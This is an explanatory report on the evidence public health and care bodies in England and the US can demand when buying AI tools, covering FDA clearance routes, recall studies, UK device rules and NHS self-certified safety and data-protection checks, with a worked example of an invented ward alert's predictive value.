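# Evidence standards for public procurement of AI tools in health and social services

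## How public bodies buy AI for care, and what suppliers claim

Public procurement is how publicly funded bodies choose and pay outside suppliers. In health and social care, these bodies now buy artificial intelligence (AI) software that drafts clinical notes, reads scans, flags patients who may be getting worse and helps decide who receives care. An evidence standard is a binding or voluntary rule about the proof a supplier must offer before anyone buys. Standards for AI tools are newer and looser than those for medicines, which have been demanding for decades. A supplier can meet some AI standards by signing its own declaration.

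### Who buys

England's National Health Service (NHS) buys through many separate bodies. Most hospitals belong to NHS trusts, public bodies that sign their own contracts. Integrated care boards plan and pay for health services in their areas; there have been 36 since April 2026, down from 42, according to NHS England's *Integrated care boards in England*. Local councils are responsible for social care and buy tools for their social workers. There are also national programmes, such as a fund launched in July 2023 that supported AI for chest scans in 66 of the 124 acute hospital trusts. NHS England, which runs the service nationally, has led much of this work, but the government's 2026 health bill would abolish it and move its functions into the health department, according to The King's Fund, a health think tank.

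Public bodies normally have to put large purchases out to competition and score the bids that suppliers submit. Framework agreements shorten the process: a central body vets suppliers once, and local buyers then choose among them. Digital Health News' *NHS SBS launches £900m healthcare AI solutions framework* (2026) describes one such agreement, worth £900m, which will run from May 2027 to May 2035. The agreement has eight lots, including imaging, predictive analytics and operational efficiency, and buyers may hold a small competition or award a contract directly. Marcus Baw, a GP and clinical safety officer, called the agreement "free money for mega corporations" in comments to the same outlet.

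In October 2026, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers of ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. NHS England does not endorse any of them and checks only that their submissions are complete, so each local body must make its own choice. Some trusts buy scribes together, as those in South West London did with help from the Health Innovation Network. The network's *Procuring Emerging Technologies in the NHS* describes a market in which products change month to month and buyers often have little evidence to go on.

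In the United States, cities, counties and states own public hospitals, and the Veterans Health Administration runs a national health system for veterans. Its parent, the Department of Veterans Affairs, lists 367 uses of AI, and about 4,000 of its staff use an ambient scribe, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise*. State Medicaid agencies, which cover people on low incomes, also buy software, some of it for deciding who qualifies for care and how much they get.

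Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, matters here mainly because it pays hospitals. Its payment rules can make a tool profitable to use without making it work any better. In July 2026, the agency that runs Medicare proposed a payment category called Software as a Medical Service, for programs that turn patient data into a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation (Becker's, *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*). The agency issued its final outpatient rule in early November (Muoio, 2026, *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*). Any payment to hospitals under the new category depends on the terms of that final rule, which may differ from the July proposal.

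### What they buy

The tools fall into six rough groups, according to the job they do.

| Job | Example | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | A scribe drafts the note of a clinic visit | The clinician corrects and signs it |
| Triage | An app sorts requests for appointments by urgency | Urgent patients get seen first |
| Diagnosis | Software marks a possible tumour on a chest X-ray | A radiologist looks again and may order a scan |
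| Risk prediction | An alert scores ward patients for the chance of collapse | A nurse or doctor goes to the bedside |
| Monitoring at home | Sensors send readings from a patient's house | A nurse or care worker phones or visits |
| Allocation of care | An algorithm proposes weekly hours of home help | A social worker or agency sets the package |

The boundaries between product categories are blurred, and a small change in function can greatly change how a product is classified. When the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) built its evidence standards framework, now a voluntary list of 21 standards, it sorted digital products into tiers by function. *The NICE Evidence Standards Framework for digital health and care technologies* (Unsworth, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) put an electronic prescribing system in the lowest tier if it gave no advice about individual patients,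 and in the highest if it did.

Much therefore depends on the intended purpose, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the tool is for, who should use it, on whom and in what setting. Staff may use it for something else. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) treated its AI scribe as "high-impact", a federal label that requires extra risk management. Its inspector general (VA OIG) found that the department did not give that label to two general chat tools that staff could also use with patient information. Department leaders compared the chat tools to search engines.

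### Five claims, and one invented alert

A supplier may make any of five claims about a tool, and each needs its own kind of proof.

1. The software works as specified.
2. Its outputs are accurate.
3. Staff act on them.
4. People are better off.
5. The tool saves money or time.

A hospital alert might read pulse, blood pressure and blood results from the electronic record and flag ward patients likely to need intensive care, or to die, within a day. Engineers can prove on a test bench that it reads the right fields, gives the same score for the same inputs and puts a flag on the screen within a minute. These tests don't show whether the score is accurate. If the developers trained the alert on patients whose nurses took observations every hour, and nurses at the hospital buying it take them every six hours, the software will run without faults but use readings that are up to six hours old.

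The second claim needs patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. Suppose it admits 1,000 people in a month, 50 of them deteriorate, and the alert flags 40 of those 50. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is 80%. Of the 950 who stay stable it leaves 855 alone, so its specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly passes over, is 90%. Both figures would look well in a brochure. On the ward, though, staff see 135 flags, of which 95 are false alarms. The positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged patient really is a case, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. (The negative predictive value, the chance that an unflagged patient really is stable, is 855 out of 865, or 99%, but 95% of all the patients were going to stay stable anyway.)

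Predictive value also changes with the population. If the alert is used in a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it produces 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value falls to about 7%.

A single accuracy percentage is misleading here, because an alert that never fired would be right 95% of the time in the first hospital. Joshi and Cushnan (2020) warn NHS purchasers about this problem in *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care*. They also tell buyers to ask where the supplier set the threshold, the score above which the tool raises a flag, because lowering it catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. Suppliers often quote the area under the curve, which covers all thresholds at once and is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. Joshi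 and Cushnan call this measure helpful, and it is helpful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how a tool performs at the one threshold a ward will use.

Even an accurate alert may not change care. Doctors may stop responding after being called to 95 stable patients. The alert also adds little if nurses had already called for help in 30 of the 40 true cases before it appeared. Shared electronic records, an older technology, provide a real example. Bowden and Coiera (2017), in *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, reviewed studies of these records in emergency and out-of-hours care. In a group of emergency departments and clinics around Memphis, staff opened the shared record in 6.8% of encounters. Bowden and Coiera describe a chain that runs from using a system, through getting information and making a decision, to a changed process and finally a changed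 outcome, with no guarantee that one step leads to the next. They advise measuring at several points, since researchers who measure only the final outcome cannot distinguish a bad record from a good one that nobody opened.

Suppose a doctor sees every flagged patient within half an hour. Patients benefit only if the early visit leads to treatment that helps. If intensive care is full, a patient seen sooner still waits just as long for a bed, while some of the 95 stable patients get blood tests and antibiotics they did not need. A tool has clinical utility if using it improves decisions or outcomes, and accuracy figures cannot establish that.

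Testing a tool's effect requires a comparator, normally the care people would get without it. Suppose a hospital switches on an AI alert in March and deaths on its wards fall from 20 a month to 15. The alert may have caused the fall, but so may the end of winter or the arrival of a new consultant. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign the alert to patients or wards at random, so the groups differ only by chance and by whether they get the tool. Statisticians can then work out how large a difference chance alone would produce. Real-world evidence comes from data gathered in ordinary care, usually without random assignment. It can cover far more people, in the conditions where the tool will be used, but the wards that chose the alert may already have been better run.

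The fifth claim, that the tool saves money, can fail even when the alert saves lives. At a quarter of an hour each, 95 false alarms take up nearly 24 hours of doctors' time a month. More patients go to intensive care, which is expensive, and when someone goes home early another patient takes the bed, so the hospital's bill does not fall. The alert may still be an excellent purchase, because health services exist to spend money on health, but it does not deliver the savings the supplier promised. Apparent savings can also hide harm. One American study in Bowden and Coiera's review found 52% fewer laboratory tests per patient in an emergency department that could see shared records, but its researchers did not calculate the money saved or check whether patients had missed tests they needed.

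The order of the claims does not hold for paperwork tools, since an AI scribe can save time without affecting anyone's health. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) gives a figure of up to 2 or 3 minutes saved per consultation and suggests that clinicians could see more patients. Timing consultations can test only the first of these claims.

Published evidence is much scarcer beyond the second claim, at least in radiology, where researchers have counted it. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 products certified for sale in Europe. They ranked the evidence on a six-level scale: technical function, accuracy, diagnosis, treatment, patient outcome and cost. By March 2023, 34% of the products had no published evidence, and another 35% had evidence only on technical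 function or accuracy. The other 31% had at least one paper at a higher level. Studies that compare radiologists reading images with and without the software also count as higher, so the share with proof of better health must be smaller. Fewer than half of the papers added since the team's 2020 count were independent of the vendor. Large breast-screening trials have come out since. A manufacturer may also hold unpublished evidence, and Joshi and Cushnan tell buyers they can ask for the technical file.

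### Three questions for three different bodies

Whether a supplier may sell an AI tool as a medical device is a matter for the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in the UK and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the US. Joshi and Cushnan describe the mark that a medical device must carry as a "minimum threshold", which certifies that the device is safe, performs as intended and does more good than harm. However, the manufacturer decides what the device is intended to do, so a tool intended to flag patients can perform as intended without saving lives.

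Health technology assessment is a formal judgement of whether a tool works well enough at its price to be worth public money. NICE does these assessments for England. The US has no national equivalent, and Medicare and private insurers each decide what they will cover.

The last question, whether the tool will work here, is for the buyer to answer, because nobody else knows how often the hospital's nurses take observations. That frequency alone could make our invented alert fail in this hospital, even if it had a device mark and a favourable national assessment.

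In July 2026 NHS England and the MHRA wrote to trusts about new guidance on which ambient scribes are regulated as medical devices. Under the guidance, some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review fall outside device regulation. Scribes intended to support diagnosis or treatment are still covered. The letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), leaves trusts responsible for safe use in both cases, so they have more to check themselves when they buy a scribe that is not regulated as a device.

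### How a medicine gets there

A new medicine takes a much more prescribed route, which The King's Fund's *Access to new medicines in the English NHS* (2020) lays out. After laboratory tests, a small first trial checks safety. A second, typically randomised, looks at dose and effect, and a third randomises a larger group of patients to the medicine or to standard care. The MHRA then decides whether to license it. Only after that does the question of money arise, and NICE answers it by dividing the extra cost by the extra health:

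(cost of new treatment − cost of standard treatment) ÷ (QALYs from new treatment − QALYs from standard treatment)

A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life weighted by the quality of life in that year. A medicine that costs £12,000 more than the usual treatment and adds half a QALY costs £24,000 per QALY gained. NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY in its technology appraisals, raised from £20,000 to £30,000, so this medicine would probably pass. NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates.

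Integrated care boards must by law fund medicines that NICE recommends, normally within three months, as the health minister Zubir Ahmed (2026) confirmed in *Integrated Care Boards*, a written answer to Parliament. But NICE's chief executive admits in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS implementation of NICE recommendations 'not joined up enough', says chief executive* that this does not happen everywhere.

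Most AI tools do not go through the same sequence of assessment as medicines. A BMJ editorial from summer 2026, *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*, argues that decisions about a £10bn AI programme should be as open and as firmly based on evidence as those about medicines. There is a case for treating software differently. Unsworth and colleagues note that digital products change quickly, while conventional assessment relies on published studies that take time and money to produce. A pill is also the same in every hospital, whereas the effect of an AI alert depends on the ward where it is used. This second difference seems to call for more evidence from the places where tools are used, and it is not a reason to skip trials.

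England has begun to treat a few health technologies more like medicines. Under the National HealthTech Access Programme, NICE assesses selected technologies, and those it recommends receive a funding mandate like the one for medicines. One of the first two topics, announced in February 2026, is a group of AI-assisted tools. NICE aims to publish its final guidance between April and June 2027.

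## What FDA review of medical software shows a buyer

The FDA reviews software only if it counts as a medical device, and then only for the use its maker has stated. Before giving any weight to FDA clearance, a hospital needs to know whether the agency reviewed the tool and what evidence the agency asked for.

### When software counts as a device

US law defines a device mainly by its purpose, which the FDA calls its "intended use". A product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease, according to the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*. A company unsure whether its product is a device can ask the agency for a formal ruling, but it doesn't have to. When a supplier tells a hospital that its tool is not a device, that may be only the supplier's own reading of the law.

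In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for developers, explains that one of these is software for the administrative support of a health care facility. The statute's examples include billing, appointment schedules and determining eligibility for health benefits. The FDA would probably never review an algorithm that proposes weekly hours of home help, regardless of how it affects the people whose hours it cuts.

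Clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient, is harder to place. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes it from the device definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
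2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about the patient or in general.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria for deciding whether software is a medical device. The first two concern the software's inputs. A radiologist's written report is medical information, while the scan itself is an image, so almost any tool that reads scans is a device. A single blood glucose result is also information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. The agency acknowledges a continuum between information and patterns, and some of its examples seem inconsistent.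 It treats hourly heart-rate readings as a pattern, but not a lung patient's average daily step count.

The third criterion requires that the software not replace or direct the professional's judgement, so a ranked list of treatments meets it but a specific instruction to give one of them does not. The user must also be a health professional, which under the guidance includes clinical social workers. Software that advises patients or family carers is a device, although the FDA does not regulate some of it under older policies.

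The fourth criterion is mostly about disclosure. The FDA recommends that a supplier state, in language the user can follow, who the tool is for, which data it uses and how the developers built and tested it. The software should also warn the user when a patient's data are missing. Tools for urgent decisions fail this criterion whatever they disclose, because users who have seconds to act on an alarm can't check the reasoning behind it. The guidance also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which gets worse when people are in a hurry.

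### One exempt tool and one regulated tool

The FDA's example of an exempt tool is for patients with end-stage kidney disease. It compares the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics in the patient's record with practice guidelines and gives the doctor a list of treatment options. It uses no images or signals, and the decision isn't urgent. The doctor can see which guideline the software applied, how the patient matched it and whether any data were missing. The tool meets all four criteria, so the supplier can sell it without FDA review.

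A sepsis alarm also uses the patient's record, but it warns staff that a patient may have a life-threatening condition now. It fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because staff have no time to check it. It is therefore a device, as are similar tools that American hospitals use, such as the Epic sepsis model. The hypothetical ward alert described earlier in this report would also be a device. Its six-hourly readings might count as separate measurements rather than a pattern, but it would still warn staff about patients who could die within a day.

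Another of the FDA's examples shows that the exemption depends little on the strength of the evidence. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Although the decision isn't urgent and the software only lists options, the FDA still considers it a device because the supplier doesn't adequately disclose which information the software uses, which variables drove a recommendation, or details of the data such as patients' breast density and ethnicity. On the FDA's reasoning, the supplier could avoid regulation as a device by disclosing these things, without running a new study.

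### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a tool as a regulated device if it gave one specific recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease. Critics argued that the agency had added conditions not in the statute. One of them now chairs the Senate's health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the agency replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. It quotes the commissioner, Marty Makary, as saying the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The current version, dated 29 January, makes one small correction.

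The four criteria did not change, because only Congress can change them. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion, so it is legally a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria, the FDA now says it will use enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to apply the device rules. This policy also covers some prediction software. The FDA illustrates the boundary with pairs of similar tools.

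| FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the same problems within the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
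| Recommends one care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Drafts a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |

The differences within the pairs are in urgency and type of data, not accuracy, so a poor model of one-year risk could reach a hospital without anyone at the FDA having seen it. The supplier should still disclose its validation results to meet the fourth criterion, and that disclosure may be the best evidence a hospital can get for these tools.

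The guidance gives no general test for when only one option is appropriate. In one example, software may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The software itself estimates those probabilities, so whether it should be exempt depends on its accuracy, which the FDA will not have checked.

FDA guidance doesn't bind the agency or the public, and a future commissioner could reverse the current guidance as quickly as Makary reversed the previous version. A hospital signing a five-year contract for one of these tools would benefit from agreeing in advance who pays if the supplier later needs clearance.

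In the same week the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, which McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, identifies as the final version of December 2017. Law firms give different dates for the withdrawal, 6 January in Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) and 7 January in Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The guidance came from an international forum of device regulators. Chen (2026), in *SaMD Clinical Evaluation*, lists its three parts as valid clinical association, analytical validation and clinical performance. For a ward alert, valid clinical association means that the readings it uses are linked to deterioration, analytical validation means that the software turns those readings into the right score, and clinical performance means that the score picks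 out the right patients.

None of the three parts requires proof that patients do better, so the withdrawal did not remove a requirement for outcome trials. The withdrawal may have little practical effect, because the FDA still refers developers to the international version in its new decision support guidance.

### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts the tools it regulates into three classes by risk. Most devices in class I, the lowest-risk class, and some in class II need no review before sale. The others normally take one of three review routes.

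| Route | Which devices | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Most moderate-risk devices (class II) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low to moderate risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence |
| Premarket approval | Most high-risk devices (class III) | The device is safe and effective, with clinical evidence |

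Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public files on all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 came through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and 2 through premarket approval.

In a 510(k), the company names an older device, called the predicate, with the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The statute, as quoted by the consultancy Johner Institute, requires "appropriate clinical or scientific data if deemed necessary". The FDA sometimes demands clinical data, and Lenz (2023) writes in *When Should a 510(k) Include Clinical Data?* that companies often disagree with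 the agency about when they need it.

Suppose one company wins De Novo authorisation for software that marks possible tumours on chest scans, after showing that it finds 90 of 100 known tumours in stored images. A second company names this product as its predicate, and its own software finds 88 in a similar set of images. If the FDA accepts a difference of that size, the second product goes on sale. A third company compares its software with the second product and finds 86. Each comparison may be sound, but no company has followed patients to see whether earlier detection led to treatment or a longer life. None had to, because each new product was judged on whether it resembled the last one.

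The invented figures also show how performance can decline from one generation of devices to the next. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, warn that small added risks can build up this way. They report that a third of AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices without AI. Windecker and colleagues add that FDA rules do not stop a company from using a voluntarily recalled device as its predicate.

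De Novo and premarket approval require more evidence than 510(k) clearance because the company cannot rely on similarity to a predicate device. But the FDA may authorize a diagnostic tool based on evidence of its accuracy, and neither route guarantees that a trial measured patients' health. The route is still worth looking up because a De Novo file is more likely than a 510(k) summary to describe clinical testing of the product itself.

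### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

Suppliers retrain AI models, and a retrained model may behave differently from the one the FDA reviewed. A company normally has to return to the agency before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It doesn't have to return for changes it specified at the start in an approved predetermined change control plan. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans. In the agency's guidance, it asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

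The maker of a ward alert might plan to retrain it every year on records from new hospitals. The protocol could allow the release of a new version only if its sensitivity is at least 80% and its specificity at least 90% on a test set the developers have never used for training. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can release each version that meets these thresholds without making a new submission. It could not use the plan to start selling the alert for children, because that would change the intended use.

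The arrangement makes sense for software because a supplier that had to reapply for every improvement might leave a worse model in use. But the version a hospital tested before purchase may not be the one it runs a year later. A retrained model can pass testing on the company's data and still perform worse at one hospital. A buyer can ask for a copy of the plan, notice before each update and the right to repeat its own tests. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, call these plans a starting point and also want hospitals to track performance over time.

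### What the public files contain

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices it clears, and several teams have reviewed large numbers of these summaries. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices they reviewed, or 56%. According to the summaries, the companies had done no such study for another 218 devices. The summaries for the remaining 180 did not indicate whether a study had been done.

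A "clinical performance study" can be modest. The 505 included 193 retrospective studies, which typically run the software on existing records or images. Another 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised. The summaries for the other 259 did not give the design. Only 29% of the 505 included results by sex, 23% included results by age, and just over a third included the sensitivity.

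Lin and colleagues reviewed 691 devices cleared by July 2023 and found even less. Six files reported a randomised trial and three reported patient outcomes such as survival. The demographics of the people studied were missing from 95.5% of the files. The two teams defined their categories differently, so their percentages don't match. Among files that gave a sample size, the median was 300. Only 43 of the 691 gave a positive predictive value, and fewer than a quarter gave the sensitivity, which a hospital would need to calculate that value itself.

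Abulibdeh and colleagues used the longest list, the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of these devices to registered trials, four of which were retrospective. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. Three trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

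The paper's title says that only three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes", a stronger claim than the method can support. The team found trials through registry links in the FDA's own summaries, and it could not open every summary. It would have missed any trial that a summary did not link to, such as one that began after clearance or one that a university ran abroad. Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 devices with a prospective or randomised study in a shorter list, so the team's count of 34 devices with prospective evidence must be too low. Even if the true number of devices with outcome trials were several times higher than reported, it would be a small share of these products.

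### Recalls

A recall is a correction or withdrawal of a product already in use. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance year and specialty, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

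A later analysis makes the link look weaker. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 903 devices that Windecker's team had described. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other differences between the devices, the researchers found that those whose files did not say whether there had been a study had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as those whose files reported one. The interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no link. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, again with wide uncertainty.

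Hardware explains part of the pattern. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12% of products that combined software with equipment, compared with 2% of software sold on its own. Lin and colleagues' list of recalls includes a probe handle that could crack and a battery that ran down too fast, neither of which reflects the quality of an algorithm. The list also includes an imaging product that could bring up another patient's scan for comparison.

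A clean recall record is weak evidence of accuracy. An alert that misses a third of deteriorating patients may never prompt a recall, because each missed patient looks to staff like someone who became ill without warning. If a product has no clinical study, I would ask the supplier for more evidence, but I wouldn't take the gap as a sign that the product will fail.

### What clearance is meant to prove

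Defenders of the FDA can fairly reply that much of this criticism concerns matters outside the agency's remit. By law, the FDA judges whether a device is safe and effective for its stated use, not whether a hospital or an insurer will get good value. A program that correctly measures the volume of a heart chamber is effective for that use, and it would be odd to demand a trial with deaths as the outcome. Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defends 510(k) as the right approach for most devices. By his figures, 98% of the devices that need review before sale take this route, so AI products that use it are not getting special treatment.

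The FDA also knows more than its public files show. Companies send it more than it publishes, and it receives reports of malfunctions and injuries after products are sold. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight. They had no comparison group of devices without AI, so they cannot say whether AI products are tested less well than other devices.

I think the reply defends the FDA successfully, but the hospital still has more to do. For the program that measures heart chambers, clearance and a check on local scans may be nearly enough. A ward alert needs more evidence, because a hospital buys it to get patients treated sooner. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that payment rules make matters worse by covering cleared devices whatever their effect on patients, which gives companies little reason to study that effect. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances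 that expire unless the company produces confirmatory data, and the FDA and Medicare are already running pilots that give early access in exchange for data.

A buyer can start with the intended use in the clearance file. If the FDA cleared a tool to help radiologists put adult chest scans in order of urgency, the clearance doesn't cover using it to rule out disease, or to read children's scans with no radiologist present. The summary will name the predicate, which is the earlier device the tool was compared with, and may give the number of patients and hospitals that supplied the test data. If those numbers are missing, the hospital can ask the supplier for them before it signs a contract.

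### The European and British routes

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, an independent certifier called a notified body must examine the manufacturer's evidence. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a scoping review, finds that the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation but does not specify how to study AI devices. The review also finds it unclear how the duties of those who run such studies fit together under the device rules, the clinical trials rules and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. A hospital buying in late 2026 therefore cannot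 assume that its supplier already meets them. It also has less public information than an American buyer, because Europe had no dedicated public list of AI devices when Windecker and colleagues looked.

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older EU directives and put much software in class I. The manufacturer of a class I device usually declares that its own product meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA, while higher classes need a certificate from an independent approved body. Britain also accepts CE-marked devices, and will accept those that meet the newer EU regulation until at least June 2030. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. The MHRA has said it wants to move more software into the higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission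 to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. Some ambient scribes are exempt from the device rules. An NHS trust may therefore be considering a tool that no outside body has examined, and it can check by asking the supplier for the device class and, above class I, for the certificate.

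## Safety and data protection checks that suppliers complete themselves

Medical device rules don't cover some of the software the NHS buys, but England has three other checks that apply whether or not a tool is a medical device. The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) are a standard form about the product. DCB0129 is a clinical safety standard for the manufacturer, and DCB0160 is one for the organisation that uses the tool. NHS England writes the form and publishes the standards, but no national body routinely checks whether anyone has met them.

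### What the DTAC form covers

The supplier fills in the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) form and the buyer reviews it. Its five parts cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability (whether the product can exchange data with other systems), and usability and accessibility. NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) guidance for buyers and suppliers* describes a February 2026 version that has 25% fewer questions and fully replaced the old one on 6 April. Some of the deleted questions duplicated other paperwork. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed* (2026) reports that NHS England also dropped the rule that the supplier's clinical safety officer must take NHS Digital's training.

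For an ambient scribe, the data protection checks cover recordings of patients talking to their doctors. The supplier may have to attach a data protection impact assessment, which sets out what personal data the tool uses and how that could harm people. The law firm Bird & Bird lists further duties for scribes, including the Data Security and Protection Toolkit (the NHS's self-assessment of how an organisation handles patient data) and Cyber Essentials (a government-backed certificate of basic security).

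None of the five parts measures benefit, so a completed form gives buyers little reason to feel assured that a technology is effective. Yet NHS England's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* tells developers that buyers who see one "feel assured they are buying a safe and effective technology". A hospital that wants accuracy figures or trial results has to ask for them separately. NHS England's *How Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) works* tells buyers not to write their own versions of the form, but lets them add requests on matters the form doesn't cover.

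### Hazard logs and safety cases

Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, to oversee a search for ways the product could harm patients. The hazard log lists each hazard with its causes, likely severity and what the manufacturer has done about it. The safety case is all the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a safety case report summarises it. DCB0160 requires similar work from the hospital or care provider that deploys the product.

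A supplier can use one DCB0129 safety case for every customer, but each customer has to write its own under DCB0160 because a safeguard that works in one setting may not work in another. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and an AI scribe leaves it out of the draft note. The supplier's hazard log might rate the possible harm as severe and list the doctor's review of the draft as the safeguard. That may be enough in a clinic where the doctor signs each note before seeing the next patient. In an emergency department where doctors sign their notes at the end of a shift, they may no longer remember the conversation, so the hospital needs another safeguard, such as a check against the allergies already on record.

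Both standards are about harm, so the safety case would be sound if the supplier could show that doctors catch every missing allergy, even if correcting the drafts took longer than typing the notes.

The standards have less legal force than many descriptions suggest. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018, although NHS England's guidance for developers calls them legally required. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with such standards, in force from July 2025, and widened it in February 2026 so that it can cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use those powers when it revises the two standards, and its public consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026. In focus groups held before the consultation, participants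 wanted to keep the standards mandatory but thought that the standards neglected AI and that the means of enforcing them were too weak.

### How many tools have the documents

In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards, asking how many digital technologies they used and how many had safety cases. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* reports that 178 organisations gave figures, covering 14,747 technologies. (A press release about the team's later work gives 14,848.) A product used in ten trusts counts ten times, because each trust needs its own DCB0160 safety case.

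About 70% of the technologies had no documented safety assurance, 17% had safety cases under both standards, and the rest had a safety case under only one. These shares come from the roughly 8,500 to 9,300 technologies for which organisations could answer the safety questions. The average organisation had fully assured 35% of its technologies, twice the overall share, so organisations with more software tended to have fully assured a smaller proportion of it. Thirteen organisations, including a trust with 50 technologies, had both safety cases for everything they used.

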